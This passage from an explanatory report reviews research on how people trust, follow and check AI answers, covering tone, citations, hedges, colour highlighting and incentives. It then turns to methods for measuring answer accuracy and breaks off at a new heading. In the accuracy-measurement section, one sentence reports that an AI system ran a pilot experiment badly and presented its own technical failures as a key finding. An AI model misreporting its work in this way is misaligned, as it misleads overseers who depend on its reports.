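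Claude also used about 70 words per question where the human partners used 14, and its sentences were twice as long. Its text was harder to read by standard readability formulas, which count things like long words and long sentences, so simple wording can't explain why it was more persuasive. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may take dense, sophisticated text as a sign of expertise. This doesn't contradict the research on processing fluency, since a well-organised text can still use long words, but it shows that a readability score is a poor measure of how convincing a text will be.

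The researchers then looked for features of each partner's messages that could explain Claude's advantage. They counted the words and measured how positive the language was. They also counted hedges such as "maybe", intensifiers such as "deeply", and *maximizers*, words of extreme degree such as "completely" and "totally". When they analysed all five features together, only maximizers explained a statistically significant part of the advantage, about 1.4 of 7.9 percentage points.

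The analysis doesn't rule out an effect of length. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.4 and 10.9. The finding about maximizers is only a correlation, because nobody assigned partners to use more or fewer of them. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used more maximizers than Claude but was no more persuasive overall than the human partners.

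Hedges did not predict whether people went along with their partner, which seems to contradict Rathi and colleagues. This may be because people who read a "maybe" in the middle of a 70-word argument can also weigh the argument itself, whereas participants in the geography experiment had only the hedge to go on.

The flood-barrier experiment can't settle the question of length either. Personal analogies made the answers about 21 words longer, and both warmth and analogies made them easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and analogies were no longer significant, although the combined pattern remained. Because length and readability changed along with the style, the researchers could not tell which of these affected people's confidence. The experiment is therefore not evidence that length and readability don't matter. Researchers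 would have to vary them separately from tone to find out.

### Citations

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it can also inspire trust in those who never follow it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each on any subject and to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. The citations linked to relevant web pages for some participants, and to pages from earlier participants' unrelated questions for others.

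The researchers added even the relevant citations after ChatGPT had written its answers. They searched Google for pages that matched each answer and attached the top results, so the "[1]" a participant saw after a sentence referred to a page that ChatGPT had not used.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings (calculated from the published test statistic). The test also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so the result is probably less certain than the test implies.

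According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, which would mean that people responded to the mere presence of a bracketed number. The detailed results are less clear. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, so at least some people noticed a difference. When people had inspected a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

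Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, was enough to count as checking. People also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. That could mean that checking reduced their trust, or that they checked because they were already suspicious. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, which follows from the theory that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them.

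The experiment shows that citations can raise trust. Because it didn't measure whether the answers were correct, it doesn't show whether citations raised trust more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

### Work that looks finished

People increasingly use AI to produce whole documents, programs and apps, which can look more finished than a chat reply. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) examined how people treat such work, using "fluency" to mean skill in using AI. The company analysed 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. It used its own models to check each conversation for 11 useful user behaviours, such as stating a goal or questioning a fact.

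In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than users in the other 8,621, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The difference in fact-checking is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error for two groups of independent conversations of these sizes is at most about 1.5 points.

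Users who asked for artifacts were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 9.7 points more likely to keep refining the result. They questioned Claude's work less, even though users who refined it were much more likely to question it in the sample as a whole. A general lack of effort therefore can't explain why they questioned it less.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat the work as finished because it looks finished. They may be doing tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a screen layout. Or they may be checking the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation. The third explanation is especially plausible for code, because running a program is often a better test than asking Claude whether it works.

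The data can't separate these explanations, and Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are correlations. The sample also probably leans towards early adopters who are already comfortable with AI. A better test would give people the same text, with the same errors, as either a finished-looking document or a plain chat reply, and count how many errors they found. The index is only weak evidence that a polished appearance discourages checking.

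### Where presentation has less influence

Some effects of style wear off. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude started out about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human partners but lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human partners' persuasiveness stayed the same throughout. Claude's decline was clear when it argued for wrong answers, but when it argued for right ones, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

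People seemed to learn from Claude's mistakes. After someone had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference.

This is good news, but it may not carry over to ordinary use. The participants knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and they had many chances to notice errors because the partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A chatbot that is wrong once in 20 answers gives its users far fewer chances, and they may stop looking for errors, as Illingworth suspected.

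Readers also care who information comes from, which limits what presentation can achieve. In a pre-registered experiment about nanoparticles in sunscreen, 1,059 participants rated a scientist as more trustworthy than an AI chatbot and the scientist's information as more credible. This is compatible with the results on tone, because a conversational chatbot can be more convincing than a stiff one and still less convincing than a scientist. In a related experiment, people's existing attitudes were the main influence on how they judged the chatbot's information.

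A reader can also notice that a text is well written without trusting it more. In another comparison, participants found AI-written text clearer and more engaging than human-written text but saw no difference in competence or trustworthiness. This counts against any theory that clear writing automatically produces belief. But trust ratings are a limited measure. In the flood-barrier experiment, style affected people's confidence in the experts but not their decisions, so reported trust can change without a change in behavior, and behavior can change without a change in reported trust.

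### Which cues have causal support

Randomised experiments provide evidence that four cues affect how people judge answers. A more conversational tone made false health claims more credible. Emphatic wording led people to choose an AI's answer more often than hedged wording did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers without any gain in accuracy, and adding citations raised trust slightly. The evidence on emphatic and hedged wording is probably the strongest, because each participant saw several kinds of wording and had nothing else to judge by. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the effect may be weaker in a longer answer.

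The evidence on warmth is also experimental, but the results conflict. The evidence on words such as "completely" and on work that looks finished is only correlational. Experiments with short printed statements support a causal effect for ease of reading, but that effect is hard to isolate in a chatbot's answer because making an answer easier to read usually changes its length, tone or content too.

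Most of these experiments measured what people believed, or said they would do, after reading a few answers. They show that presentation can change people's judgement even when the answers are equally accurate, but not how often this leads to a wrong decision when the answer matters to people and they are free to check it.

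## What users do with wrong answers, and what makes them check

Researchers study what people do with wrong AI answers by giving them questions with known correct answers and an AI system that is sometimes wrong, then recording which answers they submit.

### Two measures of reliance

Any test of this kind needs to measure both how often people follow the system's wrong answers and how often they follow its right ones. Researchers call following a wrong answer *overreliance* and rejecting a right one *underreliance*. A single rate of agreement can't distinguish a user who accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones from a user who accepts half of each.

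*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured what people do with a chatbot's wrong answers and what makes them check. It used seven puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

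People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so its wrong answers lowered the share solved by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. A test of reliance should therefore include a group without AI. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, and the group that never saw the AI's answers still matched 58% of them.

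Lowering overreliance can do harm if it also makes people reject right answers, and a developer who measures only overreliance would miss that harm. Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and people follow 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. They adopt about 84 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Now suppose a stern warning reduces these rates to 80% and 60%. People then adopt 2 fewer wrong answers, but also about 12 fewer right ones. They may work out some of those 12 by themselves, but that takes time.

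Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, which they call *cognitive surrender*. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone deliberately hands a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. The broader theory behind the term treats AI as a third mode of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

The experiments support the narrower claim that people who consult a chatbot often adopt its errors. Across all three, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender, but the 73% would also include people who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, so it doesn't measure how little people thought about the answer.

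### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

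The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained largely on online text would probably make something up. As intended, the model got nearly every question wrong. If its advice had been good, people would have been right to follow it, and a fall in "I don't know" answers could have meant that they had learned the answers.

In Study 1a, people without AI abstained on 36% of the questions and people with AI on 6%. The AI tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used wrong answers recorded in advance. In Study 1b, abstention fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

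In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The AI must have led some people away from correct answers they would have given on their own. If it had only led people to answer when they would otherwise have abstained, the share of correct answers would not have fallen.

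In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining, so answering paid off on average only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this rule at every question. Study 4 kept the reminders and displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do.

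| | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase abstention less when AI was available, but the results did not support this. In Study 3, where the effect of money on abstention was clearest, money raised abstention by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

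Money also made people use the AI less. In Study 3 they asked for its answer to an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They gave more correct answers as a result, but still far fewer than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the average person in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it (calculated from the shares in the table).

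These results are weak evidence of how often people meet wrong answers in practice, because stronger models answered most of the same questions correctly. The researchers tested three of them in July 2026. Judged by the published list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of six right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle, which was a blue Toyota Aygo and which ChatGPT said was a scooter.

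The experiments also don't show that good writing caused the effect, because nobody saw the same wrong answers in clumsy prose. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may stop people from pausing to consider what they know, that people may trust AI in general, or that submitting an existing answer takes less effort. The last explanation is plausible for online workers who earned a base payment of 30 pence. Some participants may also have taken the offer of AI help as a sign that the researchers wanted an answer.

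### Checking a source that is close at hand

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, put source videos on the same page as the chatbot and recorded who used them. Their 917 participants each answered nine questions, in three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The videos were news and history clips that contained the answers. They lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

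One group had only the videos. A second group also had a helpful assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the same videos. A third group had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without notice, gave plausible wrong answers in round three.

The helpful assistant mainly benefited people who skipped the relevant part of the video. Their accuracy was 27 to 35 percentage points higher than that of people who skipped it and had no AI. Among people who watched the relevant part, the assistant raised accuracy by only 3 to 7 points.

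When the assistant began giving wrong answers, people who had not watched the relevant part of the clip got only about 20% of their answers right. People skipped that part for 45% of the questions about short clips and 60% of those about long ones. When they watched it, they were only 5 to 9 points less accurate than the group without AI. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, whether the assistant's answers were right or wrong.

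Because people chose whether to watch, those who did may also have been more careful in other ways. But many people didn't check answers about a short clip, even though doing so took less than a minute. People watched the relevant part before 75% of their answers when they had no AI, but when they had it, they relied on the assistant alone for 42% of answers. This became more common from round to round.

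Some people did become suspicious. For short clips, people checked 7.9% of answers against the video after asking the helpful assistant and 15.7% after asking the deceptive one. For long clips, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Møller and colleagues point out that the experiment tested trust built up over two good rounds, not how people treat an assistant that is deceptive from the start.

### When the model knows and the user doesn't benefit

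Overreliance can't explain every bad result. In an Oxford trial, the AI models did well alone, but people who used them did not. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to imagine facing each one at home. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

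Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned model chose the best action about as often as those with one and were significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

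The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16. Users added more later in only seven of those 16.

Much of the remaining loss came between the model's reply and the user's final answer. In about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the user did not list one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were little better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

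Failing to adopt a relevant suggestion is underreliance, and making users more suspicious would probably make it worse. A better fix might be to have the model ask for missing details before it answers.

The trial is also a reason to test systems with real users. The models scored well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases users succeeded less than 20% of the time even though the model scored above 80%. Tests with simulated patients, played by a language model, also gave better results than tests with the real participants. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, so the exact figures probably don't describe current products.

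### The case for trusting a system that is usually right

Much of this behaviour may be reasonable. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, accepting its answers will often work better than relying on one's own judgement, and checking all of them would take hours. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their chatbot, for example, was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% for people working alone.

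But that comparison depends on what people would otherwise have done, because an unreliable chatbot can be better than unaided guessing and still worse than a web search. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI was also wrong half the time, but people without it could search the internet, and 93% said they did. This group answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw the AI's plain answers, and was also faster.

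The experiments show that people's trust in the AI was misplaced, but not that it was unreasonable given what they knew. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and nobody told them afterwards whether an answer was right. Someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to expect good answers. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, the fall in abstention can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the advice is usually right. If it does, most of the extra answers would be correct.

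A better system can leave its users both safer and less watchful. Suppose an older system gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and its users, who have learned to be wary, catch 60% of them and miss 80. A newer system gives 30 wrong answers in 1,000, and its users catch only 10% and miss 27. Fewer errors get through, although users are far less likely to notice each one. The newer system would do more total harm only if each missed error did more than about three times as much damage as before.

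Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and 3% of answers are wrong, a user spends about 67 minutes checking for each error found. That is worthwhile for an error that would take longer than 67 minutes to put right, such as a wrong drug dose or a false quotation in print, but not for a film question asked out of curiosity. If 20% of answers are wrong, the user spends only 10 minutes checking for each error found.

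The objection is right that people shouldn't check everything, but the 3% is an average, and errors are not spread evenly. A system that is nearly always right about famous people may often be wrong about obscure ones. A good record can also become out of date when a supplier changes the model, much as it did when Møller and colleagues replaced their assistant after two good rounds.

A sensible user would therefore check only some answers, but people seem to have little idea which ones to check. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A useful remedy would direct their attention to the answers most likely to be wrong.

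### Hedges and highlighting

One way to get users to check an answer is to express doubt in the answer itself. Kim and colleagues had people answer eight medical questions using a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of them. One group saw answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For a third, half began with a general hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

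People in the first-person group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% in the group that saw only plain answers. The group that saw general hedges answered 68% correctly, which was not significantly different from 64%. People without AI still did best, at 74%.

A hedge can also make people doubt a right answer. Within the first-person group, hedging raised users' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. General hedges raised accuracy more when the AI was wrong, from 32.8% to 48.0%, but also lowered it much more when the AI was right, from 94.8% to 83.1%.

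By these figures, a first-person hedge gains 8.4 points on a wrong answer and loses 3.0 on a right one, so it helps overall only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For the general hedge, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and some of the differences are small. Even so, a system that is rarely wrong should hedge only the answers it is likely to get wrong. How well it can do this depends on how closely its signals of doubt match its errors. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so better placement could improve on their results.

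Companies may also hesitate to use first-person hedges because people who saw them were less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for plain answers.

Colour can mark one detail as doubtful without making people doubt the whole answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. In a first experiment with 90 people, the group using an AI search tool took about half as long as the group using ordinary web search and was equally accurate on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner, and only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the web search group. The two groups rated their results as about equally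 reliable.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers coloured the measurements in some of the AI's answers. Red marked numbers to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, and green marked those with a higher probability. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both. On the easy comparisons, accuracy was similar in all groups.

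The colours worked mainly by getting people to ask a follow-up question. Among people whose first question compared both vehicles directly, 15 of 31 in the coloured groups followed up on the difficult comparison, but only 5 of 24 did on the easy one before it. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up on either comparison.

However, this was close to a best case. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult comparison, so that red would tend to appear where the answer was wrong. They used GPT-3, which is now very old. A real system will sometimes mark a true number red and a false one green, and a wrong answer in green might be more convincing than one with no colour.

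### Sources and visible contradictions

Citations can increase trust even when nobody follows them, as the previous section described, but that doesn't settle whether they increase overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how citations affected reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with AI answers that came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources.

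Explanations made people follow more answers, both right and wrong. Without an explanation, adding sources reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 78% to 68% and raised the share of right answers they followed from 67% to 73%. Sources also made people more confident, so a test that measured only confidence would not have shown this benefit.

Sources helped less when the answer included an explanation, as most chatbot answers do by default. Adding sources to explained answers reduced how often people followed wrong answers from 83% to 77%, and hardly changed how often they followed right ones. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a product that cites irrelevant or invented pages can't count on the same result.

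According to the click records, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. Some may have learned enough from the titles of the links, and others may have treated missing sources as a warning. In comments after the experiment, 29 people said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. Rejecting unsourced answers is useful only if a system finds sources more easily for true answers than for false ones.

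People were also less likely to follow wrong answers that contradicted themselves, following 70% of them compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One such answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half.

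This comparison was not randomised, and only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect. The 70% is still striking, because readers needed no outside source to find the error. The result also suggests that if a model learns to make its explanations consistent without making its answers more accurate, readers lose one of the few clues they can find in the text itself.

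### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy that left the chatbot's answers unchanged. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the other participants followed 80%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%.

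The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that pay alone has a limited effect. Immediate feedback is hard to provide outside an experiment, because a system that could identify its wrong answers could correct them. An employer could give similar feedback by checking a sample of AI-assisted work and telling staff which errors they had missed.

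The table compares the measured effects.

| Remedy | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| General hedge | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Sources, no explanation | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Sources added to an explanation | 83% → 77% | 78% → 80% |
| Contradiction in the explanation | 83% → 70% | not tested |
| Red and green highlighting | 74% → 42% | little change |
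| Pay with immediate feedback | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% |

The highlighting figures are the shares of people who chose the wrong vehicle on the difficult comparison, while the pay and feedback figures cover only cases in which people had consulted the chatbot. The tasks and models also differed, so the table can't support an exact ranking. Highlighting had the largest effect on wrong answers, but it was also tested under the most favourable conditions. Even with the best remedies, people followed more than 40% of the wrong answers.

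### Warnings, verification tools and web search

The easiest remedy is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, but none of these experiments measured its effect. Since the same notice accompanies right and wrong answers, it can't help users tell them apart, and at best it will make them check more often in general. Users may also overlook information that appears beside the answers or in introductory material, according to the first paper by Kim and colleagues, which is partly why the researchers put hedges in the answers themselves. One participant in that study thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who reads a notice that way may see it as legal cover rather than advice to check.

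A verification tool gives people an easy way to act on their doubts. Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health claims, described in the previous section, also varied whether people could check the claims. Verification tools help, according to Penn State's report on the experiment. But the experiment included no true claims, so it can't show whether the tools helped people tell true claims from false ones or made them doubt both equally.

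Many people can check a chatbot's answers with a search engine, but they may not do so. In the medical experiment, everyone was free to search the internet. Among people who saw the AI's plain answers, an estimated 19% of responses drew on their own search, compared with 93% among people without AI. First-person hedges made these searches more common, but only for the answers that carried a hedge.

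In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each of the 199 participants saw three right and three wrong answers from a chatbot and could consult any other source. Participants still relied on the chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every time because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to check.

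People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This is only a correlation, and people who think to ask a second system may be more skilled. A second AI can also repeat the first one's error if both learned from the same sources. Every model got Monica's car wrong, but each in a different way, so the disagreement alone would have given a user reason to keep looking.

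Participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, right or wrong, so they had little reason to spend time checking. People with more to lose might check more. But if checking depends mostly on a person's habits, adding a search box will do little to help people who never doubt the chatbot. A red mark on a doubtful number is more likely to help them, because they see it without looking for it.

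## How to measure the accuracy of answers

To mark doubtful answers, a developer first needs to know which kinds of answers its system tends to get wrong. Finding out takes a test with known right answers. Building the test is mostly careful, routine work, but some choices that seem minor, such as how to score "I don't know", can determine which of two systems scores higher.

### Choosing questions and reference answers

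Suppose a city council wants to test a chatbot that answers residents' questions about rubbish collection, parking permits and housing benefit. The team first writes down who will ask questions, in which languages and on what topics, and which questions the chatbot should leave to staff. The team also notes what the chatbot can look up, because a system that can search the council's web pages needs a different test from a model that answers from memory.

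Next, the team samples real questions. It can take them from phone calls and emails before launch, and from the chatbot's logs afterwards, after removing personal details. A random sample keeps the misspellings, missing details and false assumptions that staff would leave out if they invented the questions. For example, a resident may ask how to renew a permit that the council abolished last year, and a good answer has to correct the assumption. The test should also include some questions that nobody can answer yet, such as what next year's permit fee will be. Abstaining on these questions should be scored as correct.

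Rare but serious questions need a larger share of the test than they have in real life. If 5% of questions are about housing benefit, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 of them, which is too few to judge how accurately the chatbot answers them. The team can include 200 instead, then weight each group's accuracy by its real share of questions to calculate the overall accuracy. If the chatbot gets 70% of housing benefit questions and 96% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 96%, or 94.7%, even though 30% of its answers about housing benefit are wrong.

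For each question, an expert writes a *reference answer* before seeing the chatbot's answer, and records the source, the date and any acceptable variants. A second expert answers the question independently. If the two disagree, the question may be ambiguous, and the team should rewrite or drop it.

Published benchmarks often contain faults of this kind. In its latest reviews, the research group Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others did not provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In October, Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in its benchmark of factual recall (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

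Wrong reference answers also distort scores. If 4% of them are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 96%. A system that scores 99% must have matched most of the wrong reference answers, which suggests that it had access to them.

### Splitting answers into claims

A one-word answer is usually right or wrong, but a longer one can be partly right. Suppose the council's chatbot writes: "A resident's permit costs £85 a year. You can apply online, and it is valid on every street in the city." This makes four claims, about the price, the duration, the application and the area. If the permit is valid only in the resident's own zone, three claims are correct and one is wrong. The grader should rewrite each claim to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the resident's permit". The grader should also skip anything that can't be true or false, such as a greeting.

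claim accuracy = correct claims / all claims

The chatbot's claim accuracy here is 75%. If the chatbot added six true statements about the council's address and opening hours, its claim accuracy would rise to 90%, but the resident could still get a parking fine. The team should therefore also report the number of wrong claims per answer and the share of answers with no wrong claims.

These figures don't measure omissions, such as an answer that leaves out the application deadline. The reference answer has to list the facts that a good answer must include, so that the grader can count how many appear. Omissions can become more common in a new version of a model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one set of questions in the firm's coding tests, where it was more likely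 to omit key facts. The model still gained 2 points on the firm's overall index.

A list of required facts has the opposite weakness, because an answer can include all of them and add something false. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey therefore checks each piece of work against both the task's criteria and the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit.

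The grader then marks each answer as correct, wrong or abstained, and the team can add a fourth category for partly correct answers. The team should decide how to mark borderline cases before it sees any results. For example, "I'm not sure, but probably £85" is an answer, so the grader should mark it correct or wrong and record the hedge separately. "Please check the council's website" is an abstention.

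Technical failures need their own category, because a system that never had the chance to answer has neither abstained nor made a mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (roughly, how much text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these technical failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

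At least two people should grade some of the same answers without seeing each other's marks. If they disagree on 10% of those answers, a two-point difference between systems' scores may come from the graders.

### Checking the sources

When an answer cites sources, the grader has to check both whether each claim is true and whether the source supports it. Google's answer about microscopic bees had a source that supported it, but the source was a joke. A true claim can also come with a link to an irrelevant page. Two further measures cover the citations themselves:

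support rate = cited claims that their source supports / all cited claims

citation coverage = claims with a citation / claims that need one

Graders should measure both the support rate (the share of citations that support their claims) and coverage (the share of claims that have a supporting citation). An answer with 20 claims and only one citation, which supports its claim, has a support rate of 100% but a coverage of 5%. Graders should also save a copy of each cited page, since it may change before anyone questions the result.

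News answers show how many ways citations can fail. A toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists invented sources and links, attributions that nobody can verify, sources that readers can't easily open, and articles credited to the wrong outlet because several had published them. (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an association of public broadcasters.)

The toolkit accompanied a large audit of AI products, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the audit, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged the answers. They found a significant fault in 45% of about 3,000 answers, according to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*. Serious sourcing errors affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies or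 outdated facts affected 20%.

In 45% of cases, AI assistants' answers about the news had a significant fault, which headlines described as misrepresenting the news. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, so at least 25% had a significant fault without a major inaccuracy. Serious sourcing errors appeared in 31% of answers. At least 6% had both kinds of error, since 31% and 20% add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than the 45% with any significant fault.

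*Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, an announcement of the results reproduced by beSpacific, states that Gemini had significant faults in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing. Poor sourcing is a serious failing for someone who wants to check a story, but the comparison doesn't show that Gemini got twice as many facts wrong.

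The audit followed up a BBC study from February 2025 and found some improvement but still many errors. At the time, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The companies have changed all four products since, so the figures are more useful as a baseline for a repeat audit than as a description of what users get today.

### Keeping questions secret

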